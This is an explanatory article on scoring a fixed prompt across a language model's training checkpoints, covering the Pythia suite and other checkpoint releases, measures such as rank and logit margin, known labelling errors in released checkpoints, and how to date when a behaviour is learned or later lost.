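# Tracking a language model's answers across training checkpoints: when a behaviour is learned and when it is later lost

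## Training checkpoints and the model families that release them

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are short pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word such as "cabinet" is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Besides the finished model, some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With these, anyone can ask the model the same question at a hundred or more points in its training to see when the right answer first appears and whether the model later loses it.

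### From text to a probability

Pretraining is the long first phase of building such a model. The developer starts with random weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does. The developer then feeds in a batch of text and compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token at each position. An algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Each such update is called a step. The text has no labels for grammar or facts, so the model learns about things like verbs and geography only because this helps it predict the next token.

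Most of the models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head scores the earlier positions for their relevance to the current one and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. For example, the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", because "keys" is plural, but the nearest noun is singular. Attention heads have to move the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. A small model with 70 million weights may have 48 heads in 6 layers, and one with 12 billion may have 1,440.

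What comes out of the last layer is the hidden state, a vector *h*. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, set out the arithmetic that follows. The model keeps one further vector *w* for every token *v* in the vocabulary, and the token's raw score, its logit, is the dot product of the two:

ℓ(v) = h · w(v)

A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

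p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u

Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter.

He and colleagues use the word "readout" for the full set of vectors *w*. Training changes the readout as well as the hidden state, so between two checkpoints a logit can move for more than one reason:

Δℓ(v) = Δh · w(v) + h · Δw(v) + Δh · Δw(v)

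In the cabinet sentence, for example, one model with a billion weights prefers "is" after 1,000 training steps. Reading the same hidden state with the vectors *w* from the end of training produces a preference for "are". A model can therefore answer wrongly early in training even though its hidden state already holds the information for the right answer.

### What a checkpoint is, and what the method looks for

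A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from a given point in training. These weights are enough to run a prompt through the model as it was at that step. The table below follows the cabinet sentence through an imaginary training run, using invented numbers. The rank of "are" is one plus the number of tokens the model scores above it, so the highest-scoring token has rank 1.

| Step | Probability of "are" | Probability of "is" | Rank of "are" |
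|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 24,310 |
| 512 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 143,000 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 2 |

The right answers in the middle rows suggest that the model had learned to match a verb to its subject. Someone who tested only the finished model would see "is" and might well conclude that it never had. A late reversal is a sustained switch to a wrong answer after a sustained run of right ones, as happens here between steps 60,000 and 100,000. The wrong preference around step 512, before the model settles on the right answer, is an early dip.

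Researchers studied partly trained models before anyone built a suite of checkpoints for the purpose. Saphra and Lopez (2019) compared a recurrent language model's internal representations across training and found that it learned parts of speech before topic. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu and colleagues (2021) followed RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, and found that its linguistic knowledge developed early and stayed stable, while its knowledge of facts and common sense developed more slowly.

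Some developers save the optimizer's state along with the weights. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* repository does this for one model, at all 154 saved steps. The optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, and a run restarted without them does not continue exactly as it would have. Although scoring prompts requires only the weights, the optimizer's state matters to researchers who want to return to a step and resume training on different text, which is the most direct way to find out what caused a change.

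### The Pythia suite

Most research on trajectories uses Pythia, a model family from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) designed it for studying training rather than for getting the best performance out of each model. They had few alternatives to build on. By their count, the lowest number of public checkpoints for any model was 30 in the GPT-Neo family, 8 in BLOOM and 2 in OPT.

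The original suite has eight sizes. The three smallest have 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and the other five have 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. EleutherAI trained each size twice, making 16 models, once on the Pile, a public English collection from 22 kinds of source, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. It later added two smaller sizes, 14 million and 31 million, because interpretability researchers asked for them, according to its *Pythia-14M* model card. EleutherAI also repeated the runs for the five smallest sizes with other seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. These runs follow the same checkpoint schedule, according to its *pythia-160m-seed1* card.

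Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 at every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing one family with another, because a step can cover any amount of text. In Pythia a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens a step

2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000 tokens in the whole run

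The usual rounded figures are 2.1 million tokens per step and 300 billion tokens in total. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, so training makes a little less than one pass through it.

Models of every size are trained on the same batches in the same order. If the 410-million-parameter model gets the cabinet sentence wrong at step 50,000 and the 1.4-billion-parameter model gets it right, a difference in training text cannot be the reason. EleutherAI also provides a script that reconstructs the batch for any step. A reversal between two neighbouring late checkpoints can therefore be traced to the specific batches used between them, although those 1,000 steps cover about a million sequences and 2.1 billion tokens.

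Biderman and colleagues used the suite's saved optimizer states to resume training four of the deduplicated models from a point 21 billion tokens, or roughly 10,000 steps, before the end. They used the same text but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Measured gender bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. Because nothing else differed, the altered pronouns are the likely cause, and scoring saved checkpoints alone could not have established that.

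From about step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the Pile. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models mostly never developed it. A study that stopped at step 50,000 or used only small models would have missed it.

### Other public suites

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used two other families alongside Pythia. The first is a set of GPT-2 models from Stanford's Mistral project, in two sizes with five seeds each, trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The second is their own Parc family, which covers three architectures (the Pythia transformer and two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV) with six seeds each. For a given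 seed, all three architectures were trained on the same sequences at the same steps.

Each Parc step covers 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a quarter of a Pythia step. A full Parc run of 4,000 steps therefore covers 2.1 billion tokens, exactly as many as a Pythia model trains on in its first 1,000 steps. Pythia offers 12 checkpoints over that stretch, counting step 0, and Parc offers 73. This makes Parc much better for locating events in the first 1% of training, though its runs are too short to show late reversals. The two families train on different text, so results from one can't be mapped directly onto the other.

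OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Apertus provide checkpoints for larger models. He et al. used 32 public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al. (2026) searched the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus for internal directions that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. LLM360 (Amber and Crystal), Hugging Face (SmolLM3) and the Marin project have also released intermediate checkpoints.

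In the newest release, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained the 160-million-parameter Pythia architecture from scratch for 10,000 steps and saved checkpoints far more often than EleutherAI had.

| Suite | Sizes | Text in the full run | Checkpoints | Earliest trained checkpoint in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300 billion tokens, the Pile | 154: step 0, powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) |
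| Pythia-160M, dense rerun | 160M | about 21 billion tokens, deduplicated Pile | every 10 steps to 100, every 50 to 3,000, every 200 to 10,000 | step 10 (21 million tokens) |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 117M and 345M | about 210 billion tokens, OpenWebText | from step 0 to step 400,000 | step 10 (5 million tokens) |
| Parc | 130M to 169M | 2.1 billion tokens, OpenWebText | 73 over 4,000 steps | step 10 (5 million tokens) |
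| OLMo-3 | 7B | more than 5 trillion tokens | 17 in the persona study | before 0.22% of the run |
| Apertus | 8B | about 15 trillion tokens | public, spacing coarser at the start | 210 billion tokens (1.4% of the run) |

The last column matters when choosing a suite. The first Apertus checkpoint that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used is only 1.4% of the way through the run, but by then the model has read about as many tokens as a Pythia model has at step 100,000, more than two-thirds of the way through its own run. Any behaviour that depends mainly on how much text a model has read, and that Pythia learns within a few thousand steps, would already be present at the first point on the Apertus curve. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the directions they traced drift less in Apertus than in OLMo-3, and they suspect the later starting point is the reason.

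### Traps in the released checkpoints

**Step labels.** EleutherAI's first release of Pythia, now marked "v0", is still online, but some of its checkpoint labels don't match the real training step. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b-v0* card, the v0 models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters trained with batches of 4 million tokens for 71,500 steps, with a checkpoint every 500. EleutherAI then renamed those checkpoints to line up with the other sizes by amount of text, so "step1000" of the 1.4-billion model is really step 500. Because these labels are double the number of updates, anyone who uses them to plot weight changes per step across sizes will be off by a factor of two for three of the eight sizes. The old version also lacks the checkpoints before step 1,000. The current version uses a single batch size throughout, and EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* card recommends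 it to newcomers.

**Mislabelled Pythia models.** Until 27 February 2026, the model published as Pythia-14M had been trained on the deduplicated Pile instead of the standard Pile. EleutherAI apologises for the error on the model card. Pythia Paths, an independent guide to the suite, reports the same error for Pythia-31M. It adds that in the published comparison of seeds at those two sizes, the original run was trained on different data from the nine repeats, so some of the apparent variation between seeds may come from the difference in data. Copies of either model downloaded before the correction may be the deduplicated version.

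The 2.8-billion model may have worse problems. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, one researcher's write-up of attempts to repeat that training run, describes corrupted files for the standard version, in which some formats hold practically the same weights at every step. A fixed test run on these files would give the same answer at every checkpoint, which would look like a stable behaviour. Comparing the weights of two distant checkpoints before scoring anything is enough to catch this. According to the write-up, EleutherAI is repairing the files.

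Its author also suspects that the "deduplicated" 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on the standard Pile. To test this, the author restarted training from the published step-0 weights on each version of the text and checked which run stayed closer to the published checkpoints. The run on the standard text was closer in every configuration that tried both, but by small margins. In the best reproduction, the distance between the weights was 2.36 with the standard text and 2.63 with the deduplicated text. For the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, the run on the deduplicated text was closer, as it should be if that model is labelled correctly. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which seems fair.

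**Different initialisation in the two largest models.** Pythia Paths, citing a discussion on EleutherAI's issue tracker, reports that the configurations for the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models left out an initialisation setting, so these two started from a different kind of random weights from the rest. EleutherAI's changelog for the suite does not mention the difference, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the relabelled steps. If the report is correct, a behaviour that first appears in the 6.9-billion model could be due to size or initialisation, and there is no way to tell which from the suite alone.

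Between steps 512 and 3,000, a Pythia model has only two saved checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000. He and colleagues found that the readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training, roughly from step 512 to step 1,600, and only one public checkpoint falls strictly inside that window. Because the public checkpoints are so sparse, Dahiya and Blondin did a rerun with denser checkpoints to study a task in which the model must pick the correct one of two names. The model does worse than chance on this task for a while early in training, and in their run its performance was lowest at step 2,850. The public checkpoints could have shown low performance at step 3,000, but not when it was lowest.

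Dahiya and Blondin compared their rerun with EleutherAI's original run on text that neither model had trained on. The losses (the average penalty for poor predictions) differ by 0.287 at step 1,000 but stay within 0.056 of each other from step 2,000 onward. The agreement is weakest in the early part of training that the extra checkpoints were meant to show in more detail, so the step at which a behaviour is learned or lost in the rerun applies only approximately to the original.

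**Changes of text during training.** Developers of recent large models often split pretraining into stages and switch to a different, usually more selective mixture of text for the later ones. OLMo-3 has such a stage, known as midtraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues plot it on the same axis as the main run. If an answer changes near the boundary between stages, the new mixture is an obvious possible cause, but readers can miss it if the plot doesn't mark the boundary. Pythia's mixture doesn't change, but its deduplicated models train on a set of 207 billion tokens and begin a second pass through it at about step 98,700. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores, though these are averages and reveal little about its effect on any single prompt.

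In the current Pythia suite, the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, falls over the course of training to a tenth of its maximum. That maximum depends on model size, from 0.001 for the smallest models down to 0.00012 for the two largest. A thousand steps near the end therefore change the weights much less than a thousand steps soon after the peak. If a behaviour holds steady over the last 20,000 steps, it may be firmly learned, or the updates may have become too small to change it. The v0 models are even harder to compare across sizes because their learning rate fell to zero for the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights, but to a tenth of its maximum for the other sizes.

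A checkpoint from halfway through a run differs from a finished model trained for half as long. At step 71,500 the learning rate is still well above its final value, whereas a developer who had planned to stop there would already have lowered it.

Michaelov and colleagues ran every Pythia checkpoint in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with the 16-bit format that EleutherAI used in training. Coarser rounding matters most when two logits are nearly equal, as they are when a model's preference changes from one answer to another. They also left out seed 21 of the Stanford GPT-2 models because the larger model with that seed has a known fault.

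## Scoring a fixed question at every checkpoint

Producing a trajectory like the invented one for the cabinet sentence takes little compute, because each prompt needs only one pass through each checkpoint and every measure below is simple arithmetic on the logits. The hard part is making sure that only the weights differ between checkpoints, and then choosing measures that don't mislead.

### The procedure

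A good prompt has one clear answer. "The keys to the cabinet" is less clear than it looks, because "were" is as grammatical as "are". If "were" overtakes "are" at some checkpoint, the rank of "are" falls to 2 even though the model still has the grammar right. One remedy is to add words that rule out the alternative, as in "Right now, the keys to the cabinet". Another is to accept several answers and add up their probabilities, as Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) for two of the four tasks they ran on Pythia's checkpoints. In one of these, the prompt says that a war lasted from the year 1732 to the year "17", and the model has to supply the last two digits. Any ending above 32 is right, so the score is

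Σ p(y) for y from 33 to 99, minus Σ p(y) for y from 00 to 32

Where a task had exactly one right and one wrong answer, they used the difference between the two logits instead.

The next step is to check the tokens. In Pythia's vocabulary, as in many others, a word's token includes the space before it, so " are" and "are" are separate tokens. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct token is " are", with the space. Looking up "are" would give the rank of a token that hardly ever follows a complete word. The prompt must also end without a space, because " are" already includes one.

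Some words are several tokens long. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Dahiya and Blondin kept only first names that are single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. Fewer words are single tokens in a small vocabulary. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), Li and Sreedhar added 24 names to a training text, but only 2 were single tokens in the model's 8,192-token vocabulary. Ranks also can't be compared between vocabularies of such different sizes, because rank 5,000 is in the top tenth of a 50,000-token vocabulary but in the bottom half of an 8,192-token one.

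The rest is a loop:

```
fix the prompts, each with a correct token c and a wrong token w
fix one tokenizer and one numerical precision (32-bit)

for each prompt:
    check that c and w are single tokens, leading space included
    check that prompt + answer splits into the prompt's tokens, then c

for each checkpoint:
    load its weights
    for each prompt:
        L    = logits at the last position
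        logp = L - log(sum(exp(L)))
        rank = 1 + count of tokens v with L[v] > L[c]
        ties = count of tokens v other than c with L[v] = L[c]
        store step, prompt, L, logp[c], logp[w], rank, ties, top token
```

The logits are small enough to store in full. With 154 checkpoints, 200 prompts, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4 bytes per number, they take up about 6 gigabytes. Researchers who later find that the model switched to a token they hadn't considered can then score it.

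A study of late reversals has to score every checkpoint, because a search that skips checkpoints can miss them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for when Pythia models first rank the correct token at the top. They tested the final checkpoint first and, if the model was right there, used a binary search to find the first right answer. This works only if a model never goes back to a wrong answer, which they assumed and then confirmed for their own tasks. Applied to the cabinet table, the same search would stop at the last row, where the model prefers "is", and classify the model as never having learned the rule.

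### The measures

*c* is the correct token and *w* is a specific wrong one. The logit ℓ and the probability p are defined as before, and logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Rank | r = 1 + number of tokens v with ℓ(v) > ℓ(c) |
| Log rank | log₁₀ r |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / r |
| Top-k accuracy | share of prompts with r ≤ k |
| Probability | p(c), from the softmax |
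| Margin | m = log p(c) − log p(w) |
| Forced-choice accuracy | share of prompts with m > 0 |

Reciprocal rank suits the period when the model is close to getting the answer right, and log rank suits the early climb from a rank of around 25,000. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.005. Either fall raises the base-10 log rank by 0.30. Averaging the raw rank is best avoided, because a few prompts on which the model does very badly dominate the mean. At one point in Dahiya and Blondin's data, the correct token has a mean rank of 29.4 and a median rank of 13.

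The margin has a convenient property. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives, with Z for the sum in the denominator,

log p(c) = ℓ(c) − log Z

log p(w) = ℓ(w) − log Z

Z is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

m = log p(c) − log p(w) = ℓ(c) − ℓ(w)

The cancellation requires both tokens to be scored at the same position of the same prompt. Dahiya and Blondin computed the two sides separately at every checkpoint and confirmed that they matched, which is an easy way to catch mistakes in the code.

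A margin of 0.69 means that the correct token is twice as probable as the wrong one, since e^0.69 ≈ 2. The margin also fixes how the two tokens split their combined probability:

p(c) / (p(c) + p(w)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with made-up words and reports the wrong answer's share of this split as the probability that the model copies an example from its prompt.

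### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose that between two checkpoints the probability of the correct token rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while that of a rival token rises from 0.10 to 0.45. No other token has a probability above 0.20 at either checkpoint.

| Measure | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the rival | 0.10 | 0.45 |
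| All other tokens together | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Rank of the correct token | 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| In the top 5? | yes | yes |
| Margin | +0.69 | −0.41 |
| Forced choice | right | wrong |

The model has improved when scored by probability, but it has switched to the wrong answer when scored by rank, margin or forced choice. Both descriptions are correct because the two candidates each gained probability from the other tokens, perhaps because the model got better at recognising that a verb comes next, but the wrong one gained more.

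The training loss for this token is −log p(c), which falls from 1.61 to 1.20. If the sentence appeared in the training text with its correct ending, the later model would have a lower loss on it. A reversal can therefore happen without any increase in the loss, even on the sentence being tested.

### What each measure leaves out

Rank doesn't measure the gap in probability between tokens. The second-ranked token may be behind the first by 0.001 or by 0.9, and when the gap is small, a tiny change swaps them. Top-k accuracy is even coarser, and the top-5 row of the table doesn't show the switch at all.

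A token's probability alone doesn't show whether another token is more probable. The difference between two probabilities can also look negligible early in training, when every plausible answer has a low probability. In Dahiya and Blondin's name task, a sentence mentions one name once and another twice, and should end with the name mentioned once. The 160-million-weight model reaches a low point on this task at step 2,000, when the correct name has an average probability of 0.0118 and the repeated name 0.0238. The difference is only about one percentage point, but the wrong name is about twice as probable, and the average margin is −0.75.

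The margin depends on only two tokens. It can rise because the wrong token became less likely, even if the right one didn't become more likely, and it stays positive if the model switches to a third token outside the pair. Dahiya and Blondin guard against this with a stricter version that subtracts the larger of two logits, one for the repeated name and one for a name that doesn't appear in the prompt.

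Forced choice also doesn't show whether the model would give either answer, and it discards the size of the preference. At the low point just described, forced-choice accuracy is 32%, but the model's top token is neither name on 98.67% of the prompts. The median rank is 7 for the repeated name and 13 for the correct one. At the low point of the 1-billion-weight model, the median ranks are 57 and 98. Both models do prefer the repeated name to the correct one at these points, but they would almost never give either.

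### Answers of several tokens

When an answer has several tokens, the usual score is the log-probability of the whole string. The tester appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once, reads off the log-probability of each answer token given everything before it, and adds these up:

log p(a₁ … aₙ | prompt) = Σ log p(aᵢ | prompt, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Each additional token adds a negative log-probability to an answer's score, so long answers tend to score lower. Dividing the score by the number of tokens is a common correction, but it can change which answer ranks first. For example, a three-token answer with probability 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.125, which is lower than a one-token answer's 0.20. Per token, the longer answer scores higher, at −0.69 against −1.61. Evaluators should choose one rule before looking at any results. Li and Sreedhar use the total for accuracy and report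 the per-token difference as a secondary measure.

Candidates of equal length avoid the problem. Dahiya and Blondin repeated their name task with full names of exactly two tokens, and at step 2,000 the model preferred the correct full name on 7.5% of prompts, so the preference for the repeated name doesn't depend on single-token answers. In Yang and colleagues' made-up-word task, the two candidates differ only in their last part, so the log-probabilities of the shared tokens cancel and the margin depends only on that last part.

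Rank can't be computed directly for answers longer than one token, because models don't output a scored list of all possible strings. A reasonable substitute is to report the rank of each token given the correct tokens before it. The first token's rank alone isn't enough if other likely words begin with the same token.

### Rounding and ties

Running the checkpoints in 16-bit arithmetic halves the memory they need but rounds the logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so logits of 17.98 and 18.03 both become 18. If the correct token has the lower of the two, its true rank is 2, but the rule in the pseudocode gives it rank 1 because no token is strictly above it. Float16, the other 16-bit format, has steps an eighth as large in this range, so it produces fewer ties but doesn't eliminate them.

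Ties are a bigger problem further down the list. If all 50,000 logits lay between 16 and 32, bfloat16 could represent only 128 distinct values in that range, so about 390 tokens would share each value on average. Rounding alone could move a token in the middle of such a list by hundreds of ranks. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits.

Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic from the start, as Michaelov and colleagues did, removes most of these ties. Storing the number of ties is also useful, because adding it to the rank gives the worst rank consistent with the data. In forced choice, Li and Sreedhar count a tie as a wrong answer.

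### Whether sudden changes come from the measure

Rank 1 and forced choice are all-or-nothing measures. Even if the margin rises by only 0.1 per checkpoint, the forced-choice result flips at a single checkpoint. If the prompts are all very similar, their results flip together and the accuracy curve jumps. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how many sudden changes in language models arise this way, first for models of different sizes and later for checkpoints of one model.

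*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models fail and larger ones abruptly succeed. On three tasks that require written answers, these jumps remained under measures that give partial credit for overlap with the right answer, so exact-match scoring could not fully explain them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps were products of the measure. Their argument begins with an answer of L tokens. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are roughly independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

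p^L

For an answer of L = 5 tokens, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises exact-match accuracy from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls in equal steps from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Steady improvement therefore looks like a late surge when scored by exact match. Of the jumps that earlier work had identified in a large collection of tasks, more than 92% appeared under one of two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one model family with the Brier score, a squared-error measure of the probabilities, its jumps on the multiple-choice tasks disappeared. They also showed that small test sets contribute to apparent jumps. With 20 prompts, accuracy is measured in steps of 5%, so a weak model may score zero when its true accuracy is 2%.

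For single-token answers L is 1, so the p^L effect vanishes and only the cut-off remains. The remedy is to look at the margin or the log-probability, and several later groups did something similar. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored checkpoints of three models on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy and the probability of the correct choice both stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, even though the probability has no cut-off. The climb after that was gradual, so the result supports a delayed start more than a sudden jump.

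They also warn that the Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. For a question with four options, the score is the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), and lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. The score therefore halves when the model stops being overconfident, even though neither model does better than chance.

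*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many training runs that differ only in their random seed. As a continuous substitute for exact match, it uses the largest loss on any token of the answer. On an addition task, the runs still fell into two groups under this measure, one that had learned to add and one that hadn't, with few in between. Because the measure is continuous, a scoring cut-off can't have created that gap.

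The evidence closest to the present method comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who ran single prompts on Pythia checkpoints. The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Although probability is a continuous measure, this leaves some doubt about whether the change was sudden. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a smooth rise lasting 500 steps would look the same. Probability can also rise sharply while the logits change at a steady rate. If the margin between two leading tokens rises steadily from −4 to +4, the correct token's share of their combined probability goes from 0.02 to 0.98, and about half of that gain comes while the margin crosses the middle quarter of its range. A plot of the margin would show whether its growth had sped up.

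Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, also found sudden switches in OLMo-3 checkpoints, and the switches remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. By contrast, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of several thousand finished models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, so each reported jump needs its own check.

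A trajectory needs at least three curves: the log-probability of the correct token, its margin over the named rival, and its rank. If the forced-choice answer flips while the margin drifts slowly through zero, the scoring has made a gradual change look sudden. A sharp drop in the margin itself means the model changed quickly. The rank shows whether either token was near the top, and the identity of the top token shows whether a third one has taken over. Forced-choice accuracy is a useful summary over many prompts if the ranks are reported with it.

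### Designing the prompts

No measure can tell why a model gave the right answer. A model might choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because it matches the verb to the subject, or because it has come to favour "are" everywhere. To separate these, the test needs prompts on which the explanations lead to different answers. Four versions of the sentence are enough to separate the rule from two simpler habits:

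| Prompt | Matching the subject | Matching the nearest noun | Always the commoner verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | is |
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is |

If the competing pattern is to match the verb to the nearest noun, the top two rows are conflict items, where the rule and the pattern give different answers, and the bottom two are agreement items, where they give the same answer. A model that follows the nearest noun gets both conflict items wrong and both agreement items right. A model that always outputs "is" gets one item of each type right. A fall in accuracy on conflict items alone suggests that the pattern is overriding the rule, whereas a fall on both types suggests that the model can no longer handle the sentence at all.

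Li and Sreedhar use conflict items such as "Sue cried because", where the name indicates "she" but "he" is the more common pronoun in the training text. They also use agreement items such as "Tom cried because", where the name and the frequency both favour "he". They accept a result on the conflict items only if final accuracy on the agreement items is at least 0.8 and less than 0.15 below its peak.

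One of their side experiments shows why the control matters. They scored the same prompts with a simple model that predicts each token from counts of short token sequences in the training text. With counts from one of their two training texts, it got every conflict item right, which alone would look like perfect command of the rule. But it got only a third of the agreement items right, roughly what one would expect from a model that favours "she" whatever the name.

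The competing pattern can also be in the prompt. Wen and colleagues give a model several arithmetic problems whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and then ask for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the count gives 4.

A test should also include names and sentence templates that were not used to design it, since a result may depend on quirks of the original ones. Dahiya and Blondin swapped the roles and the order of the two names within each template, so that neither a name nor its position revealed the answer. They then repeated the test at the low point with four new templates. Accuracy was 30.0% with the original names and 34.2% with new ones, close to the 31.7% of the main test. Li and Sreedhar classified every trajectory using only held-out templates, and confirmed their main findings on another 864 items with new sentence frames.

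Changing the wording more freely can shift the scores considerably. Dahiya and Blondin also wrote sentences by hand with varied syntax, and 34 of them passed their token checks. At the same low points, accuracy on these sentences was 3%, 15% and 15% for the three model sizes, against 32%, 29% and 36% on the templates. The preference had the same direction on both sets but differed in strength. It is therefore better to plot paraphrases as separate curves than to pool them with the original prompts, and the set of prompts has to stay the same at every checkpoint.

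## Dating the point at which a behaviour is learned

An onset is the first checkpoint at which a behaviour meets a stated criterion. Researchers use different criteria, and the choice can move the date by thousands of steps or even reverse the order of two events. Suppose a test has 200 prompts like the cabinet sentence, and the share on which the correct verb has rank 1 develops as follows (the numbers are invented):

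| Step | Share of prompts right |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.74 |
| 6,000 | 0.83 |
| 7,000 | 0.86 |
| 8,000 | 0.88 |
| 143,000 | 0.96 |

### Four definitions of onset

Writing a(t) for the score at step t, the usual definitions give four different dates for this one curve.

| Definition | Rule | Onset here |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | first t with a(t) ≥ 0.8 | step 4,000 |
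| Sustained crossing | first of three checkpoints in a row with a(t) ≥ 0.8 | step 6,000 |
| Fraction of the best score | first t with a(t) ≥ 0.5 × the highest score in the run | step 3,000 |
| Midpoint | centre of an S-shaped curve fitted to all the scores | shortly after step 2,000 |

The first crossing is the easiest to compute, but a single unusually good checkpoint can set the date, as step 4,000 does here. Requiring three checkpoints in a row guards against this, but how strict that requirement is depends on the spacing between checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 128, 256 and 512 span only 384 steps, while three consecutive checkpoints later in the run span 2,000.

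The relative definition depends on how the run ends. If the developer had stopped at step 8,000, the best score would have been 0.88 instead of 0.96, and the threshold, which is half the best score, would have been 0.44 instead of 0.48. The onset would have moved from step 3,000 to step 2,000, even though the model at those steps would have been the same. A model whose best score is 4% also has an onset under this rule, when it reaches 2%. The rule doesn't work for a forced choice between two answers, because half of a perfect score is 0.5, which is the score expected from guessing.

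For the midpoint, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted this curve to the loss on a single token:

loss(t) ≈ b + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The fitted loss starts near b + Δ and ends near b. The learning time τ is when half the drop has happened, and λ determines how abrupt the drop is. Because the fit uses every checkpoint, one odd value has less effect on τ. But τ also depends on where the curve levels off, and it changes if the researcher fits the curve against the logarithm of the step instead of the step.

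A midpoint only makes sense if the score rises once and stays up, and many scores don't. *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) followed six Pythia models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion weights, on BLiMP's 67 sets of English sentence pairs, in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. It sorted the learning curves for all the sets by shape. Only 13% were S-shaped. Another 46% rose quickly and then levelled off, and 22% were "ill-behaved", meaning that they never settled or ended below an earlier level. The sorting was partly a matter of judgement. A fitting routine will return a midpoint for any of these shapes, so each fit needs checking against the raw curve.

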